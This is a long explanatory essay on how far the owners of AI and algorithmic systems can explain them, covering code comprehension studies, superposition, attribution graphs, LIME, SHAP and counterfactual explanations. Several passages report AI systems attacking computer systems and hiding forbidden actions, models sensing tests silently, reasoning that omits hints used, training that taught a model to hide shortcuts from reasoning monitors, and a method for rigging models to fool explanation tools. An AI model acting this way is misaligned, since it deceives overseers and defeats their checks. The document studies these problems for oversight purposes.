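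The court could demand the data and had an expert to examine it, but Facebook could not readily release information it had never assembled. An earlier duty to keep records would have helped far more than a stricter duty to publish. Meta has since spent several years listing and labelling millions of data assets, such as tables and models, so that software can trace how data moves between them. Its ignorance was therefore remediable, in Pasquale's sense, but the remedy was slow and expensive.

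### AI as writer and reader of code

As of late 2026, AI writes much of the world's new code, and often no person reads it closely. Weizenbaum's programmers had at least understood the parts they wrote before they left, but someone who asks an AI for a program may be responsible for code she has never understood.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much understanding people lose when they produce code with AI. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short program alone, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

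On this measure, a person who prompts an AI is closer to an author than to a stranger. The AI also saved participants about ten minutes of programming on average, while searching for errors took them only thirty seconds longer. But each program was a single small piece of code, and some participants expected the gap to grow with larger tasks. Ten admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One called the rest "a problem for my future self" because the tests had passed.

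The loss seems larger when the AI does more of the work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they had to add features without the agent, they did little better than the other group, and worse once the researchers adjusted for their better starting code. Students who pasted in their prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

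Both experiments used models much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people have less need to understand their code, but also less reason to read it.

Even experienced developers can submit code they don't understand. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten of them use an agent on code that was new to them. One submitted code that passed most of the tests but could not explain how it worked. Another gave a good explanation of code that failed most of the tests. Ten people are too few to say how common this is. Still, showing that software passes its tests does not show that anyone on the owner's staff can explain it.

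AI can also read code, and is much better at it than people. Meta learned about the undocumented behaviour of its data pipeline by having more than 50 specialised AI agents analyse over 4,100 files. They wrote 59 short guides, which other agents reviewed and automated jobs check every few weeks. Meta reports that getting guidance on complex tasks now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and conversations with engineers. The agents made their deepest discoveries in the comments that engineers had left in the code. Where there are no comments, an AI can work out what the code does but, like a new employee, can only guess at the reason for it.

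As of late 2026, AI can also reconstruct readable code from a finished program and write proofs that a computer checks, so proofs like the one for seL4 no longer need decades of human labour. Somebody still has to specify what the program should do, but that could help a regulator, because a specification can be far shorter than the program. If Meta proved that no user's religion affects the ads they see, the regulator could rely on that one sentence without reading the code.

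The proof would hold, however, only if Meta had correctly identified every field that contains someone's religion. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a field called "age", which may hold a person's age or how long a system keeps a temporary copy of data. Manual review can't keep up with the number of such fields, so Meta now labels them using language models and fixed rules. Even a perfect proof about hand-written code would then depend partly on a learned model's output.

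## Why the makers of learned models cannot read them

The language models that Meta uses to label its data fields are opaque in a different way from the code around them. Somebody once understood each part of an ordinary program, even if nobody now understands the whole, but nobody ever decided what each number in a neural network should do. An engineer can have every parameter of the model and the complete program that trained it and still not know why it labelled one field as a person's age.

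### Training assigns no meanings

Training starts with random parameters. The training program gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

The smallest possible network has one parameter, w, which it multiplies by its input, x. Suppose w is 3, x is 2 and the right answer, y, is 10. The network outputs 6, which is 4 too low. A common measure of error is the square of that gap, (wx − y)², and its slope with respect to w is 2x(wx − y), or −16. The slope is negative, so raising w reduces the error. If the program subtracts a tenth of the slope from w, w rises from 3 to 4.6, and the network then outputs 9.2 for the same input.

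A large language model is trained by the same procedure, with billions of parameters adjusted at once. In most of its examples, the right answer is the next word of a text. The training program changes a parameter because the change reduces the error, and it records no other reason. An engineer who finds the value 4.6 in the finished file can see which units it connects and repeat any calculation exactly, but she has no programmer or code comment to consult about what the number is for. The strategies that models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

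A model's maker might hope to label its units after training by checking what each one responds to. Early researchers found many units that responded to one recognisable thing, but also some that responded to several apparently unrelated things. One well-known unit in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Three facts in two units

The leading explanation for such units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by using overlapping patterns of values across many units, one pattern for each concept.

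Suppose one layer of a lender's network has only two units but has to represent three facts about an applicant. Training could settle on these patterns:

| Fact | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| Recent move | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| New job | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The patterns, drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, point 120 degrees apart. To test for a fact, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in the fact's pattern and adds the results. If a missed payment is the only one of the facts that applies to an applicant, the units hold 1 and 0, and the test gives 1 for the missed payment and −0.5 for each of the other two facts. Those two negative results are interference, and the network can remove them by treating every negative result as zero.

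For an applicant with a missed payment and a recent move, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the test gives only 0.5 for each fact, although both are fully true. If all three facts are true, the patterns cancel out and both units hold zero, as they would for an applicant with none of them. The scheme therefore works only if the facts rarely occur together. Most pairs of concepts in text, such as tax law and penguins, rarely appear in the same sentence.

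All three facts affect unit 1, so no single name fits it. If its value is 0.5, the applicant may have missed a payment and recently moved, or missed a payment and started a new job.

In a large network, two random patterns across 10,000 units typically overlap by about 0.01 (1/√10,000), compared with 0.5 here, so a layer could represent far more concepts than it has units, with little interference between them. But a person looking for one concept may have to examine thousands of units.

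### Splitting activity into parts

A sparse autoencoder is a second learned model that researchers train to undo this overlap. It takes the values of a layer's units, x, and converts them into a much longer list of components, f, most of which are zero at any one time. It then tries to rebuild the original values from the list. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

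The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many components at once. λ sets the balance between them. For the lender's two units, an autoencoder with three components could learn the three patterns, and each component would respond to one fact. Researchers usually call these components "features", although they are not inputs such as income.

People or AI models name each component by reading the texts that activate it, and they can get the name wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could check their names for components involved in two-digit addition by testing them on every possible pair of numbers. One component they had taken to stand for sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. No such complete check exists for a subject like refusing requests.

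The components also depend on how many the researchers ask for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a component that was active on all twelve. They found none. The components also became narrower as the researchers increased the total number of components.

### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic published attribution graphs in March 2025 to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of its components does not explain. To make one, researchers train a replacement, built from nameable components, for most of the model's calculating units. They run a prompt through it and calculate how much each active component contributes to the others and to the answer. They copy the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, without trying to explain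 it. Where the replacement differs from the original, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the weakest, which often leaves hundreds of components and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group related components by hand and suppress some of the components in the original model to see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

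*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement with 30 million components. In one example, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed components for Dallas activating components for Texas, which combined with components for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas components with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so two mechanisms were at work even in this simple case.

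To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the approximate size of the sum along one path and works out the last digit along another. When asked how it did this, however, it describes the schoolbook method. After the researchers suppressed the components for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the components for the final 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91.

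Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model also reproduced the original with an average error of 21.7%.

In some of the failures, the graph missed the most interesting step. When the researchers asked the model what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model picked out 1945, because that happened through attention. In another case, the model refused a request for a password-stealing program that was written in scrambled spelling. Error nodes covered almost all of the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

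A trained person could often see the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. At two hours each, a researcher could trace about 1,000 answers in a working year and satisfactorily explain about 250. A large bank may make that many credit decisions in a day. AI agents can now do much of this work, so labour will probably become less of an obstacle. But more labour would not have explained the other 750 if the method could not represent what the model was doing.

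### Can anyone reverse engineer a whole model?

By late 2026, two of the leading laboratories had moved away from trying to explain entire models. Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems directly.

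Lindsey's reasons for the change are largely about urgency, so it does not prove that the original goal is impossible. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what drove them. Developers also rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing their reasoning down.

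Some newer tools give useful answers without describing any mechanism. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model turns a list of activity values into a written description, and another tries to recover the values from that description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards accurate recovery of the values but does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

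The most optimistic case for reverse engineering comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Nick Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, now thinks he misread it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that when a network is short of units, each unit covers a broader concept, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated ones. Units that seem to respond to unrelated things have often developed in small steps. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

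If Cammarata is right, the two-unit example shows something a network could do but mostly does not. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative values separately, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model. He presents the argument as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

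His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on another open model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activity, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of units. Using only a description, another model could tell text that activates the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text usually has nothing to do with the unit. In a harder test, the researchers removed a unit and substituted activity simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some units do have multiple unrelated functions.

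Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or partnering with it (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*). But researchers in a programme run by Anthropic found similar evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each unit and what the unit adds to a model's output. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through a calculation. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

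One unit in a learned model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the evangelist, two otherwise unrelated concepts, because it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, so facts are spread across units even if the units involved are readable.

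That matters more as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, measured how many units 23 open models must keep active to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of its units than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many units for each word.

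Understanding a model's individual units is therefore not enough to understand the whole model, just as understanding each question in Lender B's forest is not enough to explain its vote. The new results make complete reverse engineering look more achievable than it did in 2023, and AI agents could eventually piece together far more units than people can. But nobody has yet completely reverse engineered a large language model, and an owner who needs to explain one today has only partial tools.

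### Three questions about understanding

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* website says of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". This statement combines three questions: what a system does on average, why it gave a particular answer, and what it would do in a new situation. The answers to these questions can be very different, as an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows.

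Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Both figures describe the model's average behavior, as Lender B's error profile does for its forest. Anyone able to run the model could have measured them without looking inside it.

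Explaining the wrong answers required access to the model's internal activity. Goel and colleagues found that components for detecting harm interacted with a component for refusing, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal component alone restored accuracy to 93%. This is a convincing explanation of the general pattern, and it involves attention, which the original graphs left out. It does not fully explain every answer, since 7% were still wrong. An applicant who wants to know why a neural network refused her needs an explanation of one decision, which is harder to provide than an explanation of a general pattern.

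Predicting behaviour in new situations is harder still. A tester who had tried only the plain questions would have recorded perfect accuracy, with no sign that one extra sentence could halve it. Knowing the mechanism helps, but it does not show which other sentences would trigger it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a problem, so finding none would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

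*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post, makes a similar point about the Goodfire results. testingthewaters recalls that interpretability research set out partly to anticipate harmful behaviour nobody had yet seen. A description that predicts a unit's activity on familiar kinds of text may not predict it on other kinds.

Looking inside a model can still reveal risks that ordinary tests miss. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it fails questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge without removing it. A poor test score would then be falsely reassuring, because the model might still reveal the knowledge when questioned differently.

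Such checks require access to the model's parameters. Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), but outsiders can use it only on models whose parameters are public. Goodfire's measurements and inneratom-ai's reply also relied on public parameters. Although nobody can read parameters like a rule, publishing them has some value because it lets outsiders experiment on the model and check the owner's account of it. If the owner keeps them secret, outsiders can at most test the model's outputs.

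## Explanations produced after the decision

An after-the-fact explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after the decision is made. Anyone who can run a model can try to explain its decisions without examining its internal workings. They change details in an application, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Several popular methods produce after-the-fact explanations by turning many such trials into a short list of reasons.

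With such a method, a lender could keep a complicated model and still give each refused applicant reasons. But a list of three reasons cannot describe everything that 500 decision trees did, so its value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computed.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

A short formula might describe the forest's decisions about people very similar to a particular applicant, even though none can describe Lender B's whole forest. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method based on this idea.

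LIME needs the applicant's record and the ability to run the model. It makes thousands of altered copies of her record, perhaps with more debt or a cleaner payment history, and runs each one through the forest. It then fits a simple model, g, to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the forest's output for it and g(z) is the simple model's. The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the applicant, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in the simple model. The resulting explanation lists a few features, each with a number for how strongly it raises or lowers the result.

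The method needs little computing power. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, twice the size of Lender B's, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by an image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

LIME can also expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy score did not reveal that the program would probably fail on text from other sources.

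But the result depends on which copies count as similar. Suppose Lender B's forest treats all debts below 35% of income alike and becomes much stricter above that. For an applicant who owes 30%, a narrow range of copies would show debt having no effect, while a wide range would show a large one. LIME also draws its copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the resulting uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the simple model fits the copies, which would at least show readers when no simple model fits.

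### SHAP: sharing out the credit

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) replaced them with weights derived from game theory. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference between the applicant's score and the average score as the winnings.

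To calculate the credits, start by knowing nothing about the applicant, so that the best guess at her score is the average. Then reveal her features one at a time and note how far each one moves the guess. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S is a set of features whose values are known, and v(S) is the expected output given only those values. The sum covers every set that leaves out feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

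Suppose a lender's model uses only income and missed payments. The probability of approval is 0.5 with no information about the applicant, 0.6 given only her income, 0.3 given only her missed payments, and 0.2 given both.

| Revealed first | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Average (SHAP credit) | 0 | −0.3 |

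The credits add up to −0.3, which equals the gap between her result and the average. Her income moved the result by 0.1 in both orders, but in opposite directions, so its credit is zero. An applicant who reads that zero will probably conclude, wrongly, that her income made no difference.

Once the model is given her missed payments, her income counts against her. A model might learn such a pattern if well-paid people who miss payments tend to be unwilling to pay rather than unable. The average for people with her payment record is 0.3, so at least one other income would give her 0.3 or more. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she has a good reason to dispute it, but the zero would lead her to think that a correction wouldn't help.

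The −0.3 is misleading too. With her income and no information about her payments, the probability is 0.6. If the missed payments were recorded in error, correcting the record could therefore raise the probability by 0.4 or more.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting single features can fail even on very simple functions, and proposes crediting groups of features instead. Income and missed payments would then share a credit of −0.3, which is less misleading than separate credits but doesn't tell the applicant which of the two to check.

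Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Two features require four values of v and twenty require 1,048,576, each of which is an average over many applicants. In practice, software estimates the credits from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

SHAP divides credit for a model's output among the model's features. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only method of its type that meets three conditions: the credits add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a good argument for dividing credit their way, but most applicants want to know what would happen if something changed, and credit can be a poor guide to that.

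### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem extends beyond awkward examples. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the credit it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both meet these conditions.

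A case with one feature shows why such methods fail. Suppose two lenders look only at income. Both give an applicant an approval probability of 0.4, and the average at both is 0.6, so her income gets a credit of −0.2 in each case. A slightly higher income would increase her probability at the first lender but reduce it at the second, where only much higher incomes get a high probability. Because the credit is the same at both, she cannot learn from it whether a small raise would help.

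Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this is always possible. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any credit, and there is a model that has both, because one can change how the model treats people far away from her until the average comes out right. It follows that for any rule for reading the credits,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In this example, sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of correctly identifying a model where a raise helps, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of correctly identifying one where a raise hurts. If sensitivity is 70%, specificity is at most 30%, which is no better than guessing with a coin weighted to land on "helps" 70% of the time.

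The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the average includes people outside that range. It also assumes a type of model whose output can bend freely, such as an ordinary neural network. Linear models lack this flexibility, and SHAP explains them correctly. Lender B's model is a forest, whose output changes in steps, so the theorem as stated does not cover it, but two forests could easily behave like the two lenders above.

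A guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard, and models trained on real data might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one very simple family of curves, the credit had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, changed individual features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the credits predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

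An alternative is to run the model many times. A lender that wants to know how a raise would affect the result can submit the same application with 41 incomes, from £20,000 to £60,000 in steps of £1,000. This gives the exact result at each of those incomes, as long as everything else stays the same.

### Methods that disagree

A system's owner can also choose which explanation method to use, and the choice often changes the reasons given for a decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

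Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They trained one neural network to predict COMPAS risk ratings from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those features were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was worse for a program that sorted news stories by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a correlation of 0.90.

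Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. SHAP, for example, compares an applicant with the average, while a gradient method measures the effect of a tiny change in the inputs. But someone who is given "the main reason" for a refusal doesn't know which method the lender used, and the lender can pick the one whose result is least embarrassing.

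When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers conflicting explanations from different methods and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would spare people some confusion, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

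### A model built to deceive

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest owner could manipulate these explanations. LIME and SHAP test a program on altered copies of a person's record, which often look unlike any real person's record. A program can be trained to detect these copies and handle them differently, so that the explanation hides how it decides real cases.

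The rigged model has three parts. The first uses only a sensitive feature, for instance by labelling every black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The second uses only an irrelevant feature. The third, a random forest of 100 trees, predicts whether a record is real or an altered copy, and sends those it classifies as real to the discriminatory part and the rest to the harmless one.

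Slack and colleagues tested this attack on records of 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The sensitive feature was race in the first two datasets and gender in the third. When the harmless part used a single feature, LIME ranked that harmless feature first in every case in the first two datasets and in 91% of the loan cases. The attack was less effective against SHAP, but it still moved the sensitive feature out of first place in 84% of the COMPAS cases, 100% of the communities cases and 85% of the loan cases.

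For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature zero before the attack. Afterwards, it gave race a weight of zero and a made-up feature 0.42.

The models rigged to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory ones in every case, but those rigged to fool SHAP matched them in only 75% to 91% of cases. A model rigged to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an owner would need to know which method the regulator will use. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to defend against such rigging.

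A regulator with records of real decisions could catch this owner without any explanation method, because the system would rate nearly every black defendant high risk and nearly everyone else low risk. Subtler discrimination would be harder to spot, but comparing real decisions across groups would still be safer than relying on explanations that the owner can manipulate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that owners should use simple models for important decisions instead of explaining complicated ones.

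### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Defenders of after-the-fact explanations reply that an explanation can be useful for a limited purpose without describing the whole model. The best case for this comes from counterfactual explanations, which state what different facts would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant a loan because she earns £30,000, but would have approved it if she had earned £45,000.

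A computer finds such a statement by searching for an altered record, x′, that stays as close as possible to the real one, x, but produces the desired output, y′. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the model's output misses the target, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term, d, measures how much the record has changed. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and add up the results. If incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000 and time in a job by two years, a £15,000 raise counts as 1.5 and one more year in the job as 0.5. If the extra year were enough to reach the target, the search would return it rather than the raise, even if the raise were easier for the applicant to get.

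The choice of distance measure matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year results from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a cruder measure, the search found that one student with a grade average of 2.7 would need an 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With a better measure, it found that he would need an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, with the same grades.

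The same search exposed the network's racial bias. To get an average prediction, two black students would have needed higher exam scores and would have had to be white. The search never changed a white student's race. A reader could see this bias from a one-sentence explanation, although the network had 941 parameters. But if the network's owner had let the search change only exam scores, the explanations would never have mentioned race.

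Wachter and colleagues argue that European data protection law contains no binding right to an explanation. They propose that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better result next time. The case for the counterfactual is strongest when someone wants to contest a decision. If the applicant really earns £46,000, the explanation shows her that the lender's record is wrong and that this error is the reason she was refused the loan. She doesn't need to understand how the model works, and anyone able to run it can check the claim by running it once.

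Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner in New York, could have learned from a single sentence of this kind whether the wrong answer on his COMPAS form had affected his score.

A counterfactual is less reliable as advice for the future. The search changes one feature and holds the others constant, but an applicant who raises her income to £45,000 by changing employers also resets her years in the job to zero, which may count against her. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she reapplies.

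A counterfactual explanation does not show whether the rule itself is fair. An applicant who learns that she needed another £15,000 cannot tell whether the lender demanded less from other people. She can use the explanation to correct a mistake about herself, but a regulator judging the lender's conduct needs to compare many decisions.

### Models that explain themselves

A language model can produce a fluent explanation of its own answer without a separate explanation method. The explanation may be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its explanation described the schoolbook method, although it had used a different one. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers and auditors often read this text afterwards as a record of why the model gave that answer.

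In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested how completely a model's written reasoning records what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

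In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded the models for choosing that answer. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

These hints were easy to use without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried more complicated hints that models could use only by working through them in writing. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the models had used them. This is reassuring for anyone watching a model for elaborate schemes, but less so for someone refused a loan, because a name or a postcode can influence a model without any written working.

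Written reasoning is also a poor record if a model can easily control what it writes. Cheng (2026) writes in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse record of its decisions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

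But signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models.

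A bank could easily produce the same result deliberately. If its model sometimes gave an applicant's postcode as a reason for refusal, the bank might train it to stop, and the model might learn to keep using the postcode without mentioning it. A regulator reading the model's reasons would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the regulator would have to submit the same application twice with only the postcode changed, much as Chen and colleagues did with their hints.

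## Simple models that people can read in full

If Lender A publishes its rule, a regulator who suspects it of using postcodes can read the three conditions and see that none mentions a postcode, instead of submitting test applications. A model is interpretable if a person can follow it from input to output in this way, without a separate explanation. Interpretable models can still be learned from data, so a lender that wants one doesn't have to go back to rules written by its staff.

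### Lipton's three tests

People often call decision trees and linear formulas interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that the word has no agreed meaning, and separates three properties that people may have in mind:

- **Simulatability:** a person can step through the whole model in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone could put into plain words.
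- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training method, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single answer.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear model, which multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight and adds up the results. The model is algorithmically transparent, because the mathematics of fitting such models is well understood. If every feature has a plain meaning, like income or missed payments, the model is arguably decomposable too. But at ten seconds per feature, a clerk would need nearly three hours to work out one applicant's score, and nobody could keep the whole calculation in mind. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

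Even a weight with a plain label can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Whether a model passes the test of simulatability also depends on whether someone needs to follow the whole model or only one decision. If Lender B's trees are evenly balanced, only six of the 63 questions in each tree apply to any one applicant. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a loan model made of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, such as having at least four bad past debts. The bank could give a refused applicant a short, true reason by showing her just the ground that applied to her. If two grounds applied, the bank would have to show her both, or she might fix one and still be refused on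 the other.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

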